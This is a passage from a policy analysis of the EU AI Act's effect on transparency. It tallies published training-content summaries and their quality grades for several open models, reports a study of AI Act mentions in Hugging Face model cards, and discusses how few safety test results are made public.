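The best evidence that the law has had an effect comes from training summaries, which the public can count. Earlier in 2026, only four providers had published one, all for small or open-source models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*. When enforcement began in August, researchers had found 39 summaries and thought 20 models lacked one, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. By December they had found 80 and thought 46 were missing. The number of summaries had doubled, but the share of models with one was still roughly two-thirds. The law very likely caused much of the increase, because the summaries follow a template that the AI Office created for this purpose.

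Many of the summaries are poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a method for grading their transparency and usefulness, and most of the summaries they had found by August received Cs and Ds. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page gives these results for open models:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
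|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Inkling | C+ | C+ |
| Gemma 4 | C+ | C |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| gpt-oss | No summary found | No summary found |

Kimi, Qwen and GLM models are not listed among either the graded or the missing summaries, perhaps because the researchers have not yet assessed them. The best grades mostly went to European open projects like Apertus, which already publishes its training data and so least needed a law requiring disclosure. A summary could help outsiders judge whether a model had seen its test questions, but only if it is more specific than, for example, a statement that the developer used public web data.

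Model cards have changed much less. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million cards on Hugging Face in September 2026 and found 1,394 relevant mentions of the AI Act, or 0.033%. Of the 1,012 model cards among them, 94% made a claim about compliance or responsibility, often in a sentence or two. Some owners said they complied and others passed responsibility to users, but few explained how anyone had complied. One owner claimed exemption because training the model took fewer than 10^23 operations, but that figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines and is not a strict limit.

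The 0.033% does not measure how many developers obey the law, because most models on Hugging Face come from hobbyists who may not have to disclose anything, the search covered only English text, and a company can comply without mentioning the Act. Still, users of the site have little information for checking whether developers comply.

There is even less sign of an effect on published safety tests. The EU's documentation form does not make test results public, because it is meant for officials and downstream developers. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish results, but it covers an open model only if training used more than 10^26 operations. Outsiders could not see any effect on the reports that companies send to the AI Office. A developer could have told officials in detail what an altered copy of its model can do while publishing only coding scores in its model card.
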